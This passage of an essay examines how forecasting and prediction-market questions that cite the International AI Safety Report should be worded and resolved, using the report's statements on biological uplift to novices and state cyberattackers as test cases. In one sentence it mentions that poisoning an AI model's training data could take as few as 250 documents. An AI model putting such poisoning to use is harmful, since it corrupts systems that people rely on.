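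The first-statement rule would make errors permanent. The First Key Update, for example, credited one AI system with a result that seven systems had produced between them. Good Judgment Open can review a "plain error", meaning one that is clear and obvious and would change the outcome. It did this when a United Nations agency overstated a figure for Pakistan by a factor of a thousand, and the agency corrected its data. Metaculus can also re-resolve a question. Such an exception works well for a number with a known correct value, but it is of little use for a phrase such as "could soon assist", which has no correct value to compare it with.

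### For and against the latest statement

The latest-statement rule matches how policymakers use the report, since one who consults it in March will read the newest edition. It also uses the most evidence. A forecaster who sees in December that several new trials have found uplift has a reason to update her forecast, whereas under the first-statement rule the question might have resolved in October.

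The drawback is that she also has to forecast the publication schedule. On 31 January 2026, the series' latest assessment of biological uplift was in the First Key Update, but three days later it was in the second edition. If the current text clearly supports No, and she gives the next edition a 60% chance of appearing before the question closes and a 50% chance of supporting Yes if it does, her forecast should be 30%. Setting the closing date two months later might raise the chance of publication in time to 95%, which would raise her forecast to about 48% even though nothing about AI had changed.

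A writer can reduce this problem by setting the closing date well after the expected release and adding an extension in case the edition is late. Robinhood's *CPI in October*, a 2026 inflation contract, extends its deadline if a government shutdown delays the figure. The new deadline is the day of release or six months after the shutdown ends, whichever comes first. Polymarket Guide's *Additional Clauses* uses the name "data availability clause" for terms that make a market wait for information.

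Differences in scope are harder to handle, because the newest document may barely cover the subject. If the latest statement settled the question, a short Key Update with one sentence on cyberattacks would override a full section published a month earlier. The latest statement is a good proxy for the best-informed one only if both documents cover the subject in comparable depth.

### For and against the Chair's statement

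Under the Chair rule, a question resolves on what Bengio says the report found. The best argument for this rule is that he can answer the exact question asked. The second edition doesn't state explicitly whether AI gives novices "meaningful uplift", but Bengio could say whether the writers meant that. He oversaw both editions and probably knows why a sentence uses "suggest" where an earlier draft might have used "show".

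The nearest precedent for letting the Chair's statements settle a question is Metaculus's Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to resolve a particular question. Metaculus uses these councils to avoid ambiguous resolutions on questions that might be among its top 1% by impact. But a council member agrees to apply written criteria to one question, while Bengio gives speeches and interviews for other purposes. The report's disclaimers also separate its content from his views. For ordinary questions, Metaculus tells question writers to leave the decision to its own administrators.

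The main objection to the Chair rule is that it replaces a text by about 30 writers with one person's reading of it, perhaps months later. By then the Chair will know things the writers did not, and may find it hard to separate what they found from what he now believes. For example, someone who had bet on Yes would certainly cite his claim about autonomous cyberattacks in his UN Security Council speech, though a careful resolver would exclude it because he did not present it as a finding of the report.

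Resolving a question on the Chair's remarks is riskier when money is at stake. Kalshi's 2025 rulebook bars people from trading on an outcome they can influence, and bars employees of the organisation that supplies the deciding information. Those rules would stop Bengio from betting, but they wouldn't stop traders from asking him leading questions at a conference. Influencing the report's text would be harder, because a sentence would have to get past the whole writing team.

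The Chair could also step down before a question closes, and a successor might then have to interpret an edition that somebody else oversaw. Metaculus may appoint a replacement when a council member is unavailable. According to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, Kalshi moved in March 2026 to settle a contract at the last price before the death if the person it concerns dies.

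A narrower version of the Chair rule is easier to defend. The question resolves on the report's text, and the resolver writes to the Chair or the secretariat only if a particular sentence remains unclear, then publishes the letter and the reply. This lets the resolver consult someone who knows what the writers meant without counting Bengio's later opinions about AI.

### Naming the passage in advance

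A question writer can avoid much of the dispute by choosing a document and a section before anyone makes a forecast. The writer might specify the Key information box on biological risks in the next full edition. This removes the choice between a summary and the main text, and that choice was enough to change the answer for the second edition. It also settles whether a Key Update counts.

This is also more practical. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. Confirming that a claim appears nowhere in the second edition, which has roughly 150 pages before its reference list, would take much longer. The biological section is about seven pages long, and its opening box takes a minute or two to read.

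The weakness of naming one passage is that it may be the wrong one. For example, a question that named the Key information box in the second edition would have excluded the best evidence for Yes, which is in the "Updates" paragraph. That result would be fair to forecasters, who knew the terms, but other readers would learn less from it about the edition as a whole. The next edition might also rename the section or drop the boxes, so the question writer has to describe the passage by its subject and function and name a substitute.

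For a question about a future edition, this is still the best of the four options. The forecaster can focus on what the writers will conclude, and two honest resolvers are likely to read the same words. For a question about the report's position on a given day, the latest-statement rule is the natural choice, as long as it covers cases where the latest document omits the subject.

### When the source is silent, late or gone

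The platforms agree more about revised sources than about sources that give no answer. This table combines their rules on both. The Polymarket entries draw on the archive of precedents and Polymarket's own published rules.

| Platform | The source changes later | The source is silent or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | May re-resolve a question if the first result was an error | Resolves it as Ambiguous or Annulled and gives no scores |
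| Good Judgment Open | Uses the first release unless the question says otherwise | May wait for information, post a clarification or void the question |
| Kalshi | Ignores revisions after expiry in the contracts described above | May pay out at the last traded price or refer the matter to a committee |
| Polymarket | Tends to prefer final data if the rules don't specify | May publish a clarification; holders of a digital token vote on unresolved disputes |

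Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, including when the available material doesn't address them, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question isn't. A question about whether the second edition "finds meaningful uplift" would arguably belong under "Annulled", since everyone can read the text and the dispute is about what the question requires.

Kalshi can't leave a contract without a result, because people have money in it. If the last price was 10 cents, those who bet on Yes may receive 10 cents and those who bet on No 90 cents. This is a reasonable way to divide the money, but it settles the question by traders' opinions instead of the report.

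The latest-statement rule is hard to apply to December 2025, when the most recent document in the series was the Second Key Update, which concerned safeguards and risk management. The update noted that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards after tests failed to rule out misuse for biological weapons, but it wasn't meant to assess how much AI helps a novice. A resolver could treat that remark as the latest statement, declare the document silent, or go back to the First Key Update.

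The most sensible reading is to go back to the First Key Update. It was only 41 days older and had assessed the subject directly. The later document is about safeguards, so it gives no reason to think that the writers had changed their minds. Markets on jobs data use a similar fallback. According to the terms reproduced by Polymarket Explorer, a market on the November 2025 figure would use the last available month if that figure didn't appear in time. Kalshi has a comparable clause.

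For inflation, Kalshi extrapolates instead. If the figure is missing, the exchange takes the most recent 12-month growth factor for prices and raises it to the power of 13/12, which extends a year's growth to 13 months. Inflation of 3.0% becomes about 3.3%, a figure that no statistical agency has published. A resolver who inferred "can assist" in December from "could soon assist" in October would also be extrapolating, with much less justification.

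Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the second edition and left out environmental effects, among other subjects. That doesn't mean they withdrew what the first edition said, so a question about the report's position on environmental effects as of March 2026 should use the January 2025 text. By then that text was more than a year old, and it becomes a poorer guide with each edition that omits the subject. A question writer can set an age limit for the text, beyond which the question ends without a result.

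A future edition could also cover biology and cybersecurity in a single passage. The November 2025 jobs market would have used the combined total if the Bureau had reported October and November together, but judgements can't be added up in the same way. If the edition said only that AI helps novices to cause harm "in biology and cybersecurity", a resolver couldn't tell how much of that help concerned biology.

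The series might end. An event question would then resolve No at its deadline, and forecasters would have to account for that possibility. Under the latest-statement rule, the February 2026 edition would remain the authority indefinitely. Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent unless the question forbids it, and Kalshi reserves the right to name a new source. The obvious replacement is the UN scientific panel's report, but its mandate on weapons is narrower and its wording on biological risks is firmer in places. A question could therefore change from No to Yes only because the resolver had changed sources.

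It is also hard to know when a series has ended. A market listed on Orrery asked whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics would stop publishing certain data. One of its tests was three consecutive missed releases, with none of the data appearing within 30 days of the scheduled date. That test takes a few months for a monthly series but would take about three years for an annual one. By 5 December 2026, 305 days had passed since the second edition, apparently the longest gap in the series so far. This is not yet a sign that the series has ended, because a third annual edition wouldn't be due until about February 2027. For a question writer, a fixed date is a better test than a number of missed editions.

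The most frustrating case is evidence published just after a cut-off, such as the Cambridge trial of novices. A question closing on 28 February 2026 would have been settled by a call for larger studies, even though this one had been public for ten days. The first-statement, latest-statement and named-passage rules all produce this result.

Whether it is a fault depends on what the question is for. Metaculus distinguishes questions that track what an organisation says from those that use a source as an approximation of the truth. If the question tracks the report, the trial is irrelevant until a later document in the series discusses it. If the aim is to learn whether AI helps novices, the writer should have asked about trials directly. Bengio could have considered the trial under a loose version of the Chair rule, but he would then have been giving his own view of the evidence rather than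 the report's finding.

A grace period helps only when the source is slow to record a known fact. In one earthquake market described by Polymarket Guide, the quake had to happen before August, but the official listing could appear up to a week later. The AI report has no similar process for recording late evidence. A question writer could let a Key Update published within six months settle the question, but none appears to have followed the February edition.

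Even a source that everyone accepts can leave the result in dispute. On Polymarket, the written rules take precedence over the title, and a later clarification may not change the basic intent of the question. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market in which traders argued over whether the parties' interim agreement met the requirement for a "permanent" peace. "Meaningful" is at least as open to argument, so a question that names the exact box and edition can still have no clear answer if its writer hasn't said how much help would count as meaningful.

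## How would real questions resolve, and how should they be written?

Three constructed questions show how much can depend on the passage and the rule a resolver uses:

- The novice question: does the report state that general-purpose AI gives novices more help towards a biological weapon than the internet alone?
- The state-attacker question: does it state that state-sponsored attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations?
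- The balance question: does it state that AI has tipped the balance between attackers and defenders towards attackers?

The table answers each question from one part of one document at a time and gives the phrase that decides the answer. "No" means that the part doesn't contain the statement, either because its wording is weaker or because it doesn't mention the subject.

| Document and part | Novice question | State-attacker question | Balance question |
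|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, executive summary | No: compares AI with "human experts with access to the internet" | No: "actively exploring AI to survey target systems" | No: "remains unclear" |
| January 2025, Key information box | No: "practical utility for novices remains uncertain" | Unclear: attackers are "beginning to use" AI, but state-sponsored ones are "actively exploring" it | No: "remains unclear" |
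| January 2025, main text | Yes: plans "faster than with the internet alone" | Yes: "have reportedly used general-purpose AI to support hacking" | No: "only under specific conditions" |
| First Key Update, Key information box | Unclear: AI is "uplifting" biological threats, with no mention of novices | No: no mention of state attackers | No: "a critical research question" |
| First Key Update, main text | Unclear: advice "could assist both experts and novices" | Yes: "state-linked and criminal groups are actively using AI models" | No: "currently unclear" |
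| Second Key Update | No: "could not rule out the possibility" | No: outside its subject | No: outside its subject |
| February 2026, executive summary | No: "could not exclude the possibility" | Yes: "state-associated attackers are actively using general-purpose AI" | No: "remains uncertain" |
| February 2026, Key information box | No: "unable to exclude the possibility" | Yes: "state-sponsored attackers actively use AI" | No: no mention of the balance |
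| February 2026, main text | Yes: "faster than they could with internet searches alone" | Yes: groups "associated with nation-states are using AI systems" | No: "uncertainty about whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more" |

In both editions, the novice question resolves No on the summaries and, if speed counts as help, Yes on the main text. In the first edition, Bengio mentions faster plans but reports "no significant improvement" in the plans themselves in the same paragraph, so a resolver who cares about quality could fairly answer No. In the second edition, the sentence about speed refers to finding and understanding information, and its only source is Anthropic's own document on Claude Opus 4.

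The novice question is also easy to resolve as Yes because it requires only "more help". If it had required "meaningful" help, the main text of the second edition would probably not have supported a Yes.

The January 2025 edition supports three different answers to the state-attacker question. The executive summary says only that state-sponsored attackers are "exploring" AI. The Key information box repeats this but adds that attackers in general are beginning to use AI, which a reader could reasonably take to include state-sponsored ones. The main text supports a Yes, because it lists tasks for which state-sponsored groups have reportedly used AI. However, an earlier paragraph in the main text uses "explored", so a resolver who stopped there could miss the list.

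By February 2026 the parts agree on the answer but describe the attackers differently. The International AI Safety Report uses "state-sponsored", "state-associated" and "associated with nation-states" for what seem to be the same groups. A trader who bet on No could argue that a group may be associated with a state without working for it, so the question should specify which descriptions count.

The balance question is No throughout, including in the Second Key Update, which the UK government issued in November 2025. The Second Key Update says that planting malicious documents in an AI model's training data could require "far fewer resources than building or maintaining robust defences", and that as few as 250 documents may be enough. A resolver who searched the latest document for "attack" and "defence" might take this as a Yes. That would be a mistake, because the question is about attackers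 who use AI, not attacks on AI models.

### The same questions under each rule

The table below applies the rules for choosing a statement to all three questions, assuming they opened on 1 March 2025 and closed on 1 March 2026. The named passage is the Key information box of the next full edition.

| Rule | Novice question | State-attacker question | Balance question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement: First Key Update | Unclear: "could assist" | Yes: "actively using" | No: "currently unclear" |
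| Latest statement: whole February 2026 edition | Yes: "faster than they could with internet searches alone" | Yes: "strong evidence" | No: "remains uncertain" |
| Named passage: Key information box, February 2026 | No: "unable to exclude" | Yes: "strong evidence" | No: no mention |
| Chair's account of what the report found | Unclear: "could now assist" mentions neither novices nor the internet | Probably Yes, since every part of the February text that covers it agrees | No: "unclear" |

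In the bottom row, "could now assist" and "unclear" come from Bengio and colleagues' article about the First Key Update. Bengio might answer the novice question more clearly if the resolver asked him directly.

The choice of rule changes the answer only to the novice question, but the closing date could also change the answer to the state-attacker question. If that question had closed on 31 December 2025, the latest document would have been the Second Key Update, which did not mention state attackers using AI. A resolver who counted that omission as the latest statement would have answered No, even though Bengio had reported such use in the First Key Update, six weeks before the Second.

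### What a disputed reading costs

A 30% forecast on the novice question gets a Brier score of 0.09 (0.3²) if the answer is No and 0.49 (0.7²) if it is Yes. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster's score would be more than five times as bad if the resolver used the main text of the February edition instead of its Key information box.

The choice can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose Ana forecasts 30% and Ben 60%. If the answer is No, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.36. If it is Yes, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben 0.16.

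A longer contest reduces the effect, but slowly. Suppose Ana and Ben also answer nine undisputed questions, on which Ana averages 0.15 and Ben 0.17. If the novice question resolves No, Ana wins with an average of 0.144 over all ten questions to Ben's 0.189. If it resolves Yes, Ben wins with 0.169 to Ana's 0.184. If Ana kept the same average lead, she would need 17 undisputed questions to win whichever way the resolver read the text.

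Disputes also affect what people forecast. If everyone knows the text and the resolver is equally likely to read it either way, the best forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25 however the question resolves. Careful forecasters will move towards that number, so the question will no longer show who understands the subject best.

### How real questions have resolved

A real forecast of 30% went through a similar reversal. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered a survey on AI progress by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. The median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would report a score of "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk by the end of 2025. Six forecasters on Metaculus together gave 27% on a copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*.

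In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework that defined those scores. In May, AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* said the CBRN question would resolve as Ambiguous because OpenAI now tracked the risk differently. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the final results, lists it as Yes. That resolution gave the median forecast a Brier score of 0.49, when an Ambiguous resolution would have left it unscored.

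"Yes" seems the better answer, because the new framework still had a "High" level for biological and chemical risk. A companion question about AI's ability to persuade people remained unresolved because OpenAI had dropped that category. If the survey had included a rule for renamed categories, forecasters would have known in advance how OpenAI's change would affect each question.

The Yes is weaker evidence about uplift than it may seem, because a question about OpenAI's "High" rating could resolve Yes before anyone had shown that AI helped a novice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report on a model that preceded GPT-5.2, describes the "High" level as a precaution. Epoch AI, however, concludes that forecasters were wrong to doubt that AI could meaningfully help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

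Few forecasting questions appear to name the International AI Safety Report. One that does is *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, on the play-money site Manifold. Its full title specifies "high-school educated people" and a deadline of 2030. In September 2025, a handful of traders put the chance at 70%. The market is due to close at the end of 2029.

The market resolves Yes if any of five conditions holds. One is a clear statement, from the report or one of three other named bodies, that AI has "materially lowered barriers" to creating CBRN threats for non-experts. The closest statement in the February 2026 edition is that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm". A lenient resolver might count this, but a strict one should not, because "can lower" is weaker than "has lowered" and the sentence has no equivalent of "materially".

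The market can also resolve Yes if new AI regulations or export controls cite CBRN risks from non-experts as a justification. A government could adopt such measures as a precaution, so the market could resolve Yes without any evidence that AI had helped anyone. The market's creator also offers to update the criteria if people think that would improve the question. An update may well improve it, but traders who had already bet would then hold a bet on a different question.

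The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is much more precise. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Credible reports counted if they called an attack "AI-enabled", "AI-powered", "AI-assisted" or something similar, and the criteria listed who could attribute it to a state. They also set measurable thresholds for disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million. The question resolved No, and the 67 forecasters had ended at 4%, which gives a Brier score of 0.0016. If one disputed news report had changed the resolution to Yes, the score would have been 0.92.

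### The novice question, rewritten

A better version of the novice question would be "Will the third full edition of the International AI Safety Report state that general-purpose AI makes novices more successful at laboratory work relevant to biological weapons than the internet alone does?" These terms would go with it.

| Subject | Clause | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The third full edition, in the English text first published on the report's website. Key Updates, press releases and articles do not count. | Whether "the next report" includes a Key Update or the UN panel's report |
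| Section | The main text of the section on biological risks, whatever its title, including any paragraph on updates. | Whether the summary or the main text decides |
| Actor | Novices: people with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject and little laboratory experience. | Whether help to experts is enough |
| Baseline | Novices who have the internet but no general-purpose AI. Comparing AI's answers with experts' answers does not count. | Whether a high test score is uplift |
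| Stage | Hands-on laboratory work, including harmless substitute tasks. Finding information, planning and acquiring materials do not count. | Whether help with another step is enough |
| Measure | A higher success rate or better results. Greater speed alone does not count. | Whether "faster" means "more help" |
| Phrases that count | A general statement in the writers' own voice, such as "AI helps novices succeed" or "studies show that AI improves novices' results". "Can help" counts. One such sentence is enough. | Whether the text must use the word "uplift", and whether a cautious sentence elsewhere cancels a clear one |
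| Phrases that do not count | Statements with "could", "may", "might" or "suggests", and the result of a single study without a general conclusion. | Whether a hedged sentence is a finding |
| "Cannot rule out" | Does not count, whether it describes the writers' view or a company's. | Whether a precaution is evidence of help |
| "Some experts argue" | Does not count unless the writers state that they agree. | Whether the report endorses an opinion it describes |
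| Later revisions | The first published text decides. A correction counts only if the publisher labels it as one within 30 days. | Which version of the text to use |
| Silence | If the section does not discuss novices' laboratory work, the answer is No. | Whether to go back to an earlier edition |
| Discontinuation | If no third edition appears by 31 December 2027, or it has no section on biological risks, the question is void. No other report replaces it. | Whether to wait, or to use the UN panel's report |
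| Decision | Three named readers with no bets on the question classify the text separately and publish their reasons. Two votes decide. A named reserve replaces anyone who becomes unavailable. | Who settles a disagreement |

Discussions of other markets show why several of these clauses are useful. For example, a commenter on Manifold's question about pandemic agents, *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access*, suggested that help to experts might already be enough for a Yes. Help to experts was then much better established than help to novices, so the answer could depend entirely on which group the question's author had in mind.

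The clause on "cannot rule out" deals with safety levels that companies apply as a precaution. On Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, a trader asked how the question would resolve if a company made only a vague announcement. The author replied that "extensive capacity to aid with bioweapon production" would be too vague, but that a finding of expert-level knowledge from rigorous experiments would probably count. The author considered such a finding roughly equivalent to OpenAI's "High" rating and to Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3, a set of stronger protections. Both companies applied those levels as a precaution, so a resolver who followed this comparison could answer Yes without the finding the author wanted.

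Naming the readers also prevents a dispute about whom to trust. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* was to rely on AI companies' reports, or on independent ones if people believed the companies' reports were untrustworthy, but it did not specify who would have to believe this. The terms also need a reserve, because even a well-organised platform can close, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative has since done.

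The section clause gives priority to the main text because the main text cites sources. A platform that resolves hundreds of questions might prefer the shorter Key information box and accept that the box may not mention laboratory work.

The clause about "suggests" will probably have the largest effect on the forecast. A third edition might well say that the Cambridge trial's results "suggest" some help. If a forecaster assigns 10% to a plain statement of help, 25% to a sentence with "suggests", and 65% to neither, her forecast should be 10% under these terms, which exclude "suggests", but 35% if it counted. A question writer who wanted to detect weaker evidence could reasonably include it.

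### A trial run on past editions

The question writer can test the terms before anyone makes a forecast. Several people who did not help write the terms would independently apply them to the past editions and the First Key Update. If they disagree, the writer can fix the clause without affecting anyone's score.

The answer should be No for both past editions. The first had no published evaluation of novices' laboratory work to draw on, and the only trial in the second that showed a clear benefit concerned acquisition. A reader who answered Yes for 2026 would probably have counted the "Updates" sentence about "substantially more" assistance, although that sentence uses "suggest" and covers weapons development in general. In that case, the clauses on stage and phrases need more emphasis.

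Two easy cases are not enough of a test, so the writer should add perhaps 20 invented sentences that could plausibly appear in the next edition, about half of them difficult. One might be "Novices with AI completed more laboratory steps in most trials, although few finished the whole task." Readers would probably disagree about this sentence, because the terms above do not settle whether completing more steps is "better results". The writer could then add that only completed tasks count.

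High agreement among the readers can be partly due to chance. If two readers each answer No 90% of the time, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) even if they answered at random. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining 18 percentage points the readers achieve. Agreement of 95% gives a kappa of 13/18, or about 0.72, and agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero. The test is more informative if it includes roughly equal numbers of Yes and No sentences.

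After changing a clause, the writer should recruit new readers, because the original ones will remember the discussion. Publishing the classified sentences with the question would also help, because forecasters could see how the readers apply the terms instead of guessing what counts as "a general statement".

A panel of three makes fewer random mistakes than a single resolver. If each reader has a 20% chance of misreading a passage, and the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. But if the terms are ambiguous, all three may make the same mistake, and a larger panel would not help. The trial run is therefore more useful than extra votes at the end.

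### What precision costs

The rewritten question is easier to settle than the original, but it measures less. The answer would be No even if AI became very good at helping novices make plans or acquire materials. It would also be No if AI helped with laboratory work but the writers cautiously chose "suggests", so the answer depends partly on their choice of verb.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI substantially helps novices in the laboratory. She expects a question with these strict terms to resolve Yes 15% of the time if AI does help, and 2% of the time if it doesn't. She should then expect a No about 94% of the time, and a No should lower her probability only to 27%. A Yes should raise it to about 76%.

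RAND's cyber question had a similar limitation. Its background text mentioned the 80–90% automated intrusion of November 2025, an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But the criteria excluded espionage that did not disrupt operations, so the question would have resolved No even after several more such campaigns. It measured disruption to infrastructure, which is important in itself, but it was a poor guide to how much state attackers used AI.

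A question tied to a company's terminology can be just as narrow. Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025) asks about "CBRN uplift level 1", a threshold in Google's safety policy. An early warning alert like the one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think would not count. The sole forecaster put the date after June 2036, which could reflect an expectation of slow progress in AI or of cautious reporting by Google.

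Another approach is to define the conditions by how well models perform in tests. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how the risk would change if language models met certain performance targets, and the experts predicted a substantial increase. A resolver can check whether a model has met a target, but estimating how that changes the risk of an epidemic still depends on expert judgement.

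The choice of measure can determine whether experts seem to underestimate or overestimate uplift. Epoch AI cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated it. In the survey that accompanied the Cambridge trial, similar groups overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. A question writer who used only one of these measures could easily misjudge how well experts forecast uplift.

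Asking two questions together would be better than loosening the terms. One would use the strict terms above to track what the report states. The other would ask whether a randomised trial with at least 500 novices, published by the end of 2027, will find that AI significantly increases their success at laboratory work. The trial question measures uplift more directly and doesn't depend on how a panel phrases its conclusions. But someone has to pay for the trial, so the question should be void if nobody runs one.
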